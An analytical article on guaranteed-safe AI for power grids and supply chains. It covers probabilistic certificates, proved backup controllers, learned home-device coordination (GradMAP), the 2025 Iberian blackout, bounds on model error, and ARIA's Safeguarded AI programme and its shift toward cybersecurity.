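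A score that is never negative, starts at 1 and never rises on average has at most a 1/128 chance, or 0.8 per cent, of ever reaching 128. The chance that the battery runs empty before it is full is therefore at most 0.8 per cent, however long that takes. The exact chance is about 0.3 per cent. A checker needs only the one-hour calculation, not a simulation of the future. The proof still holds if the model is slightly wrong, because it works for any probability of charging from two-thirds upwards. At 0.6, the score would rise on average and the certificate would fail.

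*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains neural networks as such scores for systems that change continuously and at random. If the score starts at no more than 1 and is at least β in every unsafe state, the probability that the system reaches its goal without becoming unsafe is at least 1 − 1/β. The method can also train the controller and its certificate together. When engineers train the controller first, they often find that they cannot certify it and have to retrain it without knowing what to change.

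Ammann gives the example of a neural network that keeps a power grid stable, where a proof by hand may be impossible but AI could find a certificate. But if the certificate's score is itself a neural network, the checker must confirm that the score falls from every one of infinitely many states, which is again a search for the worst case. For large systems, this may still take too much computation. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) checks its learned stability function for medium-sized power systems by sampling, because the burden of formal verification grows so quickly with system size. Passing such a test gives good evidence that the function is valid but does not prove it.

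### A proved backup

Engineers can pair a network with a simpler backup controller that they have proved safe, so they don't have to verify the network itself. Before each action the network proposes, a monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. If it could, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup takes over.

Suppose plants A and C are on and can supply 160 MW. A battery can add up to 20 MW, demand never exceeds 180 MW, and plant B takes an hour to start. The backup controller starts B as soon as demand passes 160 MW and uses the battery until B is ready. This works as long as the battery holds 20 MWh when B begins to start, so the monitor blocks any action that could leave it with less. Above that level, a learned controller can trade freely, and even a very bad one can lose money but can't cause a power shortage.

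The proof covers the monitor and the backup and requires no knowledge of the network. It does depend on the 180 MW limit and on B starting on time. An operator would recognize the 20 MWh as an ordinary reserve requirement. A more cautious backup leaves the learned controller less room to be useful.

Klamkin and colleagues' method has a similar structure, with the optimality gap as the test and a conventional solver as the backup. It doesn't need to look ahead, because each dispatch problem in their tests is separate. Ammann also wants monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model, which could reveal that an assumption such as the 180 MW limit no longer holds.

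### A thousand devices that cannot ask a solver

A backup solver can't help a device that isn't connected to one. Homes are adding batteries and heat pumps whose combined flexibility could replace several large power plants. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, dispatching millions of these devices centrally would take an infeasible amount of computing and communication. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn by trial and error to work together, could coordinate them, but University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* notes that grid operators have not adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees.

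*GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026), which came out of this ARIA-funded project, gave each of 1,000 simulated homes its own small neural network with 16 hidden units. A third of the homes had a battery, a third a heat pump and a third a small generator. Every 15 minutes, each network set its device's power using eight local measurements, including the electricity price, the home's net demand and the voltage at its connection. The networks did not communicate.

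The neural networks were trained together in software that simulated whole days on a standard 123-bus test grid, using three-phase AC equations. The software calculated how each home's power affected the worst voltage violation, then adjusted the neural networks to reduce both violations and cost. That calculation is slow, so GradMAP reuses each result for up to 80 small updates and limits how far the neural networks' outputs can move before it calculates again. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation GPU, three to five times faster than the best alternative.

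The penalties for violations grow while the violations persist. They are multipliers, like the prices in the proof of the £5,500 bound. But that proof relied on a linear program. Here the problem is nonconvex and contains neural networks, so the multipliers guide the training but don't guarantee anything about the result.

On one test day, accounting for voltage during training cut the worst voltage violation from 0.036 to 0.0095 and raised the cost from $4,452 to $4,724. The highest voltage was still about 1.06 times normal, above the limit of 1.05. Over 31 consecutive test days, the networks cost about 12 per cent less than a simple baseline in which batteries stay idle, heat pumps hold a fixed temperature and generators always run at full power. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the networks with a solver, so the gap to the lowest possible cost is unknown.

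| Requirement | How GradMAP handles it | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge, room temperature and generator ramp limits | The device model cuts off anything beyond the limit | Holds by construction in the model |
| Enough charge and warmth at the end of the day | Penalty during training | Tested only |
| Voltage limits | Penalty during training | Tested only, with some violations |
| Low cost | Part of the training objective | Tested only, with no bound |

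Even the guarantee in the top row depends on the model's assumption that a thermostat always keeps the room within its comfort range, which a real heat pump might not manage in very cold weather.

Proving that the voltage limits hold would require verification on a much larger scale than current work. The 1,000 networks together have 16,000 hidden units, and a day has 96 time steps, so a proof for one day would have to cover about 1.5 million unit calculations along with the AC equations. Giraud and colleagues' largest network had 750 hidden units and one time step. The units also use a smooth activation function instead of a ReLU, so the exact MIP encoding would not apply. It might be more practical to add a local backup rule and prove that it works, such as one that cuts a generator's output whenever its own voltage gets too high.

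### When solving again is enough

ARIA hopes that AI can control larger systems, faster and with stronger guarantees, than human teams could alone. A certified policy is arguably the newest part of that plan. One objection is that an operator who can solve a certified program every few minutes has little need for such a policy.

In Klamkin and colleagues' tests, the classical solver was already fast enough for ordinary dispatch. On the largest grid, it took about 0.07 seconds per case on a single processor. An American operator who dispatches every five minutes could solve that problem more than 4,000 times between dispatches, and would get an optimal plan instead of one within 1 per cent of optimal. Much of the solver's speed came from the conventional technique of adding line limits only when a solution breaks them, which made it about 250 times faster on this grid than a standard formulation.

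Dada adds that simple linear models can match learned ones on AC power flow, and that a more complex model beat the linear one on only some of the data sets. Purely data-driven models often violate the grid's physical constraints, which makes them too risky for operators.

Speed matters more when planners have many cases to solve. Simulating 10,000 versions of a day takes the solver 12 minutes and the combined method less than a second, so an operator could update a risk estimate continuously. Unit commitment is also slow enough for a speed-up to matter, but learned methods currently offer their weakest guarantees there because the problem includes decisions to turn generators on or off.

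Solving again also cannot guarantee that a feasible plan will exist. Suppose A and C are running, B needs an hour to start, and demand jumps to 165 MW. The solver can immediately certify that no plan meets demand, but customers using 5 MW still lose power. A proof covering the whole range of possible demand would have shown in advance that A and C can supply at most 160 MW. Robust optimization can provide such a proof without a neural network, as long as the operator can describe the possible demands and keep the responses simple.

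The case for learned policies is therefore strongest where a device has to act within seconds or without a connection to a solver. There may be no certified method to replace in those settings, so a learned controller with proven guarantees would add something new. GradMAP shows that networks can learn to coordinate under these conditions, but it does not yet provide those guarantees.

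## When the model does not match the system

A proof that 1,000 home controllers keep the voltage within its limits would hold only for the simulated homes and grid, just as the certificate for the £5,550 plan holds only for the program. The real plants and the real city can depart from the program in four ways:

| Cause | Example | Effect on the £5,550 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | Plant A can produce 85 MW, not 100 MW | 5 MW short, even with C at its maximum |
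| Simplified physics | The line to the city loses 3 per cent of the power as heat | 4.5 MW short until C produces more |
| Missing event | A breaks down | 90 MW short, even with C at its maximum |
| Response to the plan | The operator announces a cheap hour and customers use 15 MW more | 5 MW short, even with C at its maximum |

Engineers can correct a wrong parameter by measuring it, and they can often bound the error from simplified physics. Events missing from the model are harder to account for, because records of normal hours do not include them. Responses to the plan may be harder still, since a new plan can lead to behaviour that no earlier record shows.

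### How grid operators cope

Planners compare their models with measurements, keep safety margins, replan when new data arrive and let people overrule the software. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows where each of these safeguards can fall short.

The immediate problem was high voltage. Power plants can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb it in a fixed ratio to their output. A solar plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, even if the voltage was already rising. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW. Over about the next 20 seconds, another 1,655 MW disconnected. Each loss reduced absorption further, which pushed the voltage higher.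 By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

Voltage swings in the week before the blackout were warnings that the grid was not behaving as planned. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, describes two. On 22 April the voltage in the southwest rose by about 20 kilovolts (kV) in under two minutes, and on 24 April it fell just as fast. EPRI could not tell from the public reports whether anyone responded. The expert panel now recommends a routine check after every unexpected disconnection, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The plans for restarting the grid also needed more testing. Attempts to restart several regions from their own power plants failed, and Spain's competition regulator has warned that the restoration process has never been fully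 tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

A safety margin can cover errors that nobody has identified. Running A and B instead of A and C costs £250 more and leaves 20 MW more spare capacity, which is enough to cover every error in the table except a breakdown of A. But a margin in one quantity does not help with another. The rotating mass of Spain's generators slowed changes in frequency, and Spain had more of this inertia than ENTSO-E recommends, but its voltage margin was tiny. The grid could run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, and some plants only had to stay connected up to that same voltage.

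Planning again would have given the operator another chance to correct the schedule. EPRI notes that modern grids can recheck their voltage control four hours ahead and again closer to the time. The night before the blackout, one of the two plants chosen to control voltage in the southwest was declared unavailable, and the operator did not schedule a replacement. The number of large plants controlling voltage the next day was the lowest of 2025.

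Control room operators carried out more than 100 manual switching actions that morning, by EPRI's count. They damped two oscillations, in which power swung back and forth across the grid, but the measures they used raised the voltage. When the voltage dipped during the oscillations, they had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff could not connect the rest by hand in time. According to EPRI, rapid switching can also outpace the software that checks its effects, which typically runs every five or ten minutes.

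### Putting doubt into the model

In guaranteed-safe AI, the proof would account for some of the uncertainty about whether the model matches the system. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include this uncertainty, expressed with or without probabilities.

Suppose engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that A can produce only 85 MW. A verifier that considers both possibilities would give the plan with A and C a 90 per cent chance of meeting demand. If the engineers cannot justify the 10 per cent, they can use nondeterminism, which means listing the possibilities without probabilities and requiring the plan to work for all of them. The cheapest acceptable plan then depends on the lowest output they allow for:

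| Lowest possible maximum for A | Cheapest plan that always works | Cost if A can produce 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 90 MW or more | A and C | £5,550 |
| 70 MW to just under 90 MW | A and B | £5,800 |
| 10 MW to just under 70 MW | A, B and C | £6,100 |
| Under 10 MW | None | – |

Operations research already has robust optimization, which also plans for a range of possible conditions. In both AI and operations research, a narrow range may leave out the actual conditions, and a range wide enough to include a breakdown leaves no acceptable plan.

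Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way too. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so the world model would contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would check them all. The same approach could be useful for power plants. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), says it made its daily voltage calculations "always assuming" that every plant followed the rules, but the expert panel found that some conventional plants had not absorbed reactive power as required. A nondeterministic model would allow for each plant complying or not, and might have shown in advance how thin the margin was. But it might also have rejected the schedules for many days that passed without trouble.

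The framework's other protection is run-time monitoring, with a backup ready to take over when the system stops matching the world model. If the operator orders 100 MW from A and the meter shows 85 MW, the monitor can report a wrong parameter almost at once. Whether this warning prevents harm depends on how much time remains to act. In Spain, only 24 seconds passed between the transformer's disconnection near Granada and the loss of the links to France and Morocco.

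Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. A system is easier to verify for a shorter period, and the model has less time to become inaccurate.

### How quickly model error adds up

A footnote in the framework paper gives a simple formula for this. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that a plan meets its specification for n steps in the model. The plan will then meet it in reality with probability at least:

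> (1 − ε)ⁿ

The plan is certain to work if the model is right at every step. The chance of that is at least 1 − ε for the first step, (1 − ε)² for the first two, and so on. With one step per hour, the formula gives:

| Period | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 97.6% | 99.98% |
| 1,000 hours (about six weeks) | 37% | 99.0% |
| 8,760 hours (one year) | 0.02% | 91.6% |

These are lower bounds, and the plan may do much better, because a wrong model does not always lead to a bad plan. For example, the program that left out C's 60 MW limit still gave the right schedule at 150 MW.

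However, the formula can overstate the chance of an error-free run if ε is only an average. Suppose a model goes wrong in exactly one hour out of every 1,000, at a random time. The chance of an error in any given hour is 0.001, so the formula gives a 37 per cent chance of getting through all 1,000 hours without one, but the actual chance is zero. To use the formula, an engineer needs a limit on the chance of an error in each hour, given that none has happened so far.

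Limiting approval periods does not solve the problem on its own either. With ε = 0.001, a year of separate daily proofs gives 0.976^365, or 0.02 per cent, the same as one proof for the whole year. Verifying again helps only if someone uses the break between periods to find and correct errors in the model.

Model error can also far exceed the risk the verifier calculated. Suppose a proof limits the risk of harm over a day to one in 10,000, the figure in ARIA's sample specification. With ε = 0.001, errors in the model could add a risk of 2.4 per cent, more than 200 times as much. Lowering the proven limit from one in 10,000 to one in a million would then make almost no difference to the real risk.

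### Where ε could come from

Dalrymple and colleagues offer the formula as a very simple example and do not explain how to estimate ε. The obvious method is to run the model beside the real system and count mismatches. If none occur in 2,995 independent hours, or about four months, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that ε is at most 0.001. To be 99 per cent sure of a full year without a model error, ε can be at most about one in 870,000. Showing that by the same method would take about 300 years without a mismatch.

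Even those figures assume that conditions stay the same, that updating the model doesn't change its error rate, and that every error is visible when it occurs. The last assumption failed for C's missing limit. The method therefore works best for ordinary parameter errors, which show up often. For a rare event or a new response to the plan, ε rests mostly on expert judgement, and a proof that uses it is no more certain than that judgement.

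### The argument over engineered systems

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that anyone can build a good enough model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that the natural sciences have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules. Dickson adds that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get models and data about a system's starting state that are accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world.

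Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework paper, replies that a model has to be sound but not exact. It can establish that the voltage will stay below 420 kV without predicting its exact value. A proof can also cover every starting state within a range, so nobody has to measure the exact one. Ammann also points to a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was hard to model, so the engineers represented it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved how large the error from this simplification can be, but a monitor could detect when it gets too large.

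Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another prominent critic, does not believe that sound models of this kind can be precise enough to prove anything useful. The table of limits for plant A suggests that this depends on the case, since a range of 70 to 100 MW leads to a useful plan but a range of 0 to 100 MW does not. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This objection applies to an unconditional guarantee. If the guarantee holds only when the model is right, monitoring is useful for checking whether the model is still right.

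The two sides are closer on engineered systems than this suggests. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds also accepts that formal guarantees suit closed, well-understood domains. Ammann recommends them for non-chaotic systems that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

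The remaining disagreement is about whether a real grid is closed enough. Its physics is well known, so Dickson's point about missing scientific rules has little force here. The point about data has much more. In Spain, an operator could have known every equation of power flow and still had the wrong model. Protective equipment disconnected some plants at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected as the voltage rose, and grid operators could not monitor or control most of them.

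### Would a proof have prevented the blackout?

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, June 2025), published before the official findings, presented the Iberian blackout as the kind of incident that AI could help mitigate, given mathematical guarantees of safety. The findings suggest that the grid mainly lacked adequate voltage control. Red Eléctrica (2026) says that all prior studies met the official security criteria, which require the grid to survive any single failure. At least nine incorrect disconnections followed, so a proof that the grid could survive one would have been correct but would not have prevented the blackout. A better model, in which plants could break the rules or disconnect early, might have persuaded the operator to schedule more plants that control voltage. But once the voltage started to climb, only automatic equipment could have responded in time. The expert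 panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power control could have stopped the cascade. The panel recommends switching reactors automatically and having renewable plants respond to voltage, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* says its solutions can be deployed with existing technology. Responsibility is still disputed. Red Eléctrica blames plants that did not follow the rules, while the utilities blame its scheduling and its failure to fix a known weakness in voltage control, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). On either account, a proof based on the operator's existing assumptions would not have helped.

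Dalrymple also argues that AI could detect signs of a coming blackout far more quickly than current safeguards, but cites no test comparing the two. Grid operators already use state estimation, in which software combines meter readings with a model of the grid and looks for readings that do not fit. For example, if meters show 150 MW leaving the plants and 135 MW reaching the city, the software can flag the difference, though it may not be able to tell whether a meter or the model is wrong. To show that a learned detector is better, researchers would have to run it and the existing software on the same recordings and compare how early each warns and how often each raises a false alarm. ARIA's idea of using AI to keep grid models up to date needs a similar test.

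Faster detection might not have prevented Spain's blackout. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) describes control-centre algorithms that identified a small oscillation at 10:30, two hours before the collapse, and staff responded to the two larger ones that followed. A warning that showed how little voltage margin they had left would have been more useful. The expert panel wants European operators to develop such indicators, which would identify a weakened grid before anything disconnects.

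## What guaranteed-safe AI projects in energy and logistics have delivered

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the main practical trial of guaranteed-safe AI in energy and supply chains. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. As of December 2026, ARIA has not reported a gain over an optimization solver from any of its projects in these industries, and it has cancelled the phase most likely to produce one.

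### What ARIA wanted to show

The programme originally had three parts. One group of researchers would build languages for world models and software for checking proofs. A second would train AI systems to use those tools, and a third would apply the results in industry. Together they would produce a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the behaviour of other AI systems against a world model and a safety specification.

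In August 2024, ARIA invited proposals for the industrial part. It wanted AI tools that would improve on both the performance and the robustness of existing operations, in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Its stretch goal was for an operator to be using one in practice by 2028. ARIA planned two phases:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | £5.4 million | Just over £8 million |
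| Teams | About 10 | 2 to 4 |
| Models and specifications | Written by hand or taken from existing work | Written with AI tools |
| Expected result | Test problems, data, evaluation methods and a route to deployment | A proof of concept, then a product |

The first phase was mainly a study of what customers needed. Teams would have used the programme's AI tools to write models and prove things about them only in the second phase, so only that phase could have shown how much the tools add.

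ARIA also required that the science behind an application be well understood, and that the difficulty come from having "a lot of moving parts" or, less preferably, from slow computation. It therefore preferred problems that are hard to describe over those that are only hard to compute, which solver developers have worked on for decades. People in the field had to be reluctant to use AI because it was unreliable, and they had to have an existing predictor or controller, however approximate or costly, to compare with the new system.

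### Mainstream AI or a solver

ARIA wanted the industrial work to answer people who think guaranteed-safe AI would be worth no more to the economy than "mainstream AI". That comparison makes sense for a safety programme, because companies have little commercial reason to pay for proofs if ordinary AI earns them just as much. But a grid operator's alternative to guaranteed-safe AI is often an optimization solver, so the comparison should include solvers too.

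Suppose an ordinary AI model turns on all three plants, at a cost of £6,100. A guaranteed-safe system runs A and B for £5,800, saving £300, and proves that the plan meets demand. But a solver would have found the £5,550 plan and proved that it was both feasible and optimal. An operator who already had the solver would pay £250 more by switching to the guaranteed-safe system.

Comparing the new system with an existing controller could have exposed this problem, but that test is harder to pass in some industries than in others. American day-ahead markets already use a solver that can find a schedule costing within about 0.1 per cent of the minimum in its model, so a new system could save very little there unless it improved the model. In Britain, engineers still choose which large plants to start, and many parcel companies use heuristics, so a new system might save more in those cases even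 if it were no better than a solver.

In June 2025, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, described existing grid control as people watching thousands of data points with help from automated systems that follow fixed rules, such as an alarm that sounds when a temperature passes a threshold. This description leaves out the optimizers that American operators and NESO already use. Dalrymple also put the cost of balancing the British grid at over £3 billion a year, which is the total cost rather than the amount that better decisions could save.

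### Batteries, heat pumps and a missing solver

The energy project SAGEflex ran from February 2025 to May 2026, according to the University of Oxford. Its task was to coordinate the batteries, heat pumps and electric cars that millions of British homes are expected to have. According to the university's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, the team planned to write safety specifications and test problems, build a software platform for training and comparing controllers, and extend the platform to work with ARIA's gatekeeper.

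PSAL Oxford, the research group that led the project, lists two key outputs. One is GradMAP, the method that trained controllers for 1,000 simulated homes. The other uses reinforcement learning to adjust power limits on the processors in an AI data centre so that the centre can help steady the grid's frequency. The list includes neither the software platform nor a controller that has passed through a gatekeeper.

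It is hard to choose an existing controller to compare with GradMAP, because grid operators have not adopted learned coordination and the Oxford team considers it infeasible to dispatch so many devices centrally. Zhou and colleagues compared GradMAP with other learning methods and with the simple rule that it beat by about 12 per cent. They did not test it against a central solver or either of the two conventional approaches they discuss. In the first, distributed optimization, devices or local controllers exchange messages until they settle on a plan, which takes a lot of communication and can be slow. In the second, companies called aggregators tell the operator how much flexibility their customers have in total, then divide the operator's instructions among the homes.

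Zhou and colleagues also ran a smaller test of GradMAP, on 10 homes connected to a 13-bus grid, where a comparison with a solver looks possible. With 96 time steps a day, the test has 960 device settings, few enough for a nonlinear solver to attempt if it has the day's prices and demand in advance. The AC equations would make it hard to prove that the solver's plan is optimal, but a convex relaxation might provide a lower bound on the cost.

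A bound of this kind would help readers interpret the 12 per cent saving. If perfect planning could save 13 per cent compared with the simple rule, the networks would be achieving almost all of that, but if it could save 30 per cent, they would be achieving less than half.

The same gap appears in related work. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, present five simulated tasks for testing learned grid controllers. Two of the authors lead SAINTES, another energy project in ARIA's programme, but the paper credits other funders, so it is not evidence of what the programme has delivered. One of the tasks is unit commitment for 54 plants over a day of half-hour steps, with British demand patterns:

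| Method | Cost per day | Result on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, trained on cost alone | £1.58 million | Lines overloaded in 36% of cases, reserve too low in 7% |
| Plants turned on from cheapest to most expensive | £2.89 million | Ignores line limits when choosing plants |
| Learned controller with penalties for violations | £3.50 million | Lines overloaded in 6% of cases, reserve always sufficient |
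| Every plant on | £4.34 million | Safer, but expensive |

The safer learned controller costs 21 per cent more than the simple cheapest-first rule and still overloads lines. When Pan and colleagues reduced the line ratings by 15 per cent, the controller's overload rate rose to 16 per cent.

The comparison doesn't include a solver, although this task has only 2,592 on/off decisions. The day-ahead problems that Holzer and colleagues considered a reasonable size have at least 24,000. For the three plants, the cheapest-first rule selects A and B, which cost £5,800. A learned controller could save £100 compared with that rule and still cost £150 more than the solver's plan.

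### Medicines and how to make them

The start-up HASH leads SAILS, the programme's main supply-chain project, and works with computer scientists at Oxford. HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) describes the project's task as developing AI for chemical and biopharmaceutical supply chains. In *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains*, Pickering (2025) reported early findings from interviews with more than 35 people in the industry about how they use AI.

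ARIA says the team then interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for guaranteed-safe AI. HASH adds that it created synthetic supply-chain data for modelling and experiments. ARIA wanted this kind of work from the first phase. Synthetic data lets developers compare methods without using a company's confidential records, but savings on synthetic orders would not prove that a method beats the company's own planners.

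An Ink & Switch notebook linked to the programme gives the example of a surge in vaccine demand while a factory is short of workers and refrigerated transport is limited. Planners have to decide which sites make which medicines, how to share out stock and freight, and which shipments to reroute. Many of these decisions would fit into a mixed-integer program, so a solver is an obvious baseline.

ARIA says HASH is working with industrial partners on tools that could reduce costs and deliver more drugs on time, but it reports no measured gain over a solver or existing planning. The medicine trial in Sierra Leone, which was not part of ARIA's programme, measured a gain over a spreadsheet, not over an ordinary forecast combined with a solver.

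The drug-manufacturing project is a partnership between AstraZeneca and the University of Birmingham, which lists it as active from January 2025 to November 2027. Dalrymple described its task as developing a mathematical framework to simulate biopharmaceutical manufacturing. A simulator is a world model rather than a controller, so the first test is to compare its output with measurements from a real factory. Comparing it with a solver would make sense only once someone used it to choose how to run the process. Neither Birmingham's project listing nor ARIA's programme page includes either comparison.

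The project's end date is 20 months later than the one ARIA originally set for the first phase. ARIA has said it might extend a few projects that had made exceptional progress, but Birmingham's listing gives no reason for the later date.

### From power grids to firewalls

ARIA dropped the machine-learning part first. It had planned to award an £18 million grant to one organization, with applications due by 1 October 2025. It had already offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, according to its archive of funding calls. It stopped the competition close to the deadline.

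ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview with Dalrymple, explains why. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months was more capable than Dalrymple had expected. Many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it, and Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant.

The money went into tools for modelling and proof, which ARIA now wanted to use for software and computer hardware as well as physical systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections over the open internet. The plan also included power grids as systems to defend. Their control systems once used dedicated wires but now often use the internet, which exposes them to attack.

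In 2026, before the new programme thesis came out in May, ARIA announced that it would not go ahead with the second phase of the industrial part, which covered cyber-physical applications (those in which software interacts with physical processes). ARIA's programme page still lists the phase as cancelled. First-phase projects could continue to their planned end dates.

In the May thesis, Ammann, who had taken over as director, puts cybersecurity first and keeps energy, transport and supply chains as targets for when the tools have matured. The target is now applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, whereas in the 2024 call the target was billions in total, so the new standard may not be lower.

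ARIA took applications for cybersecurity projects until 1 July 2026 and has since put £22 million into eight of them. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA had planned to spend less than £14 million on both phases of the original industrial work. It had also left verified software out of the 2024 call because it thought the AI community already considered that application feasible and valuable.

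### Too little value, or a more urgent need

ARIA does not mention solvers in its explanation for the change. It had intended the industrial projects to demonstrate a safer way to provide access to powerful AI, by giving customers a checked application for one job instead of a general-purpose chatbot. This could reduce the danger only if the riskiest models were not openly available, and ARIA now says that rapid progress has disproved that assumption. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. Meanwhile, AI has made cyberattacks a more urgent problem, and Dalrymple expects work on software to produce results sooner.

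On this account, the grid and supply-chain projects were partly meant to show that gatekeepers work, so ARIA could lose interest in showing that without concluding that AI had little to offer these industries.

None of the published results discussed here shows a gain over a solver, and where solvers are already in use, there may be little left to save. A sceptic could conclude that ARIA had also found too little value in this work. But the first phase could not settle whether it had value, because its teams were not yet using the AI tools ARIA wanted to test. ARIA also made its decision while some projects were still running, and it still lists grid balancing and supply-chain management among its intended applications.

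The evidence therefore favours ARIA's explanation, though most of it comes from ARIA itself, and both explanations could be partly true. Testing, the usual alternative to proving software correct, cannot rule out every fault. Proofs have been too expensive for most large programs, so AI that writes them cheaply would give many users a guarantee they have never had. American grid operators, by contrast, already get a dual bound every day. This difference is a reason to expect AI-written proofs to add more in software than in day-ahead scheduling, though ARIA does not make this argument.

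Ammann has not ruled out another call for applications in 2027, the programme's final year. That would leave little time to get a new controller into a working control room. A team could still run the first phase's test problems through both a commercial solver and an AI system, and publish the costs, bounds, violations and computing times side by side.
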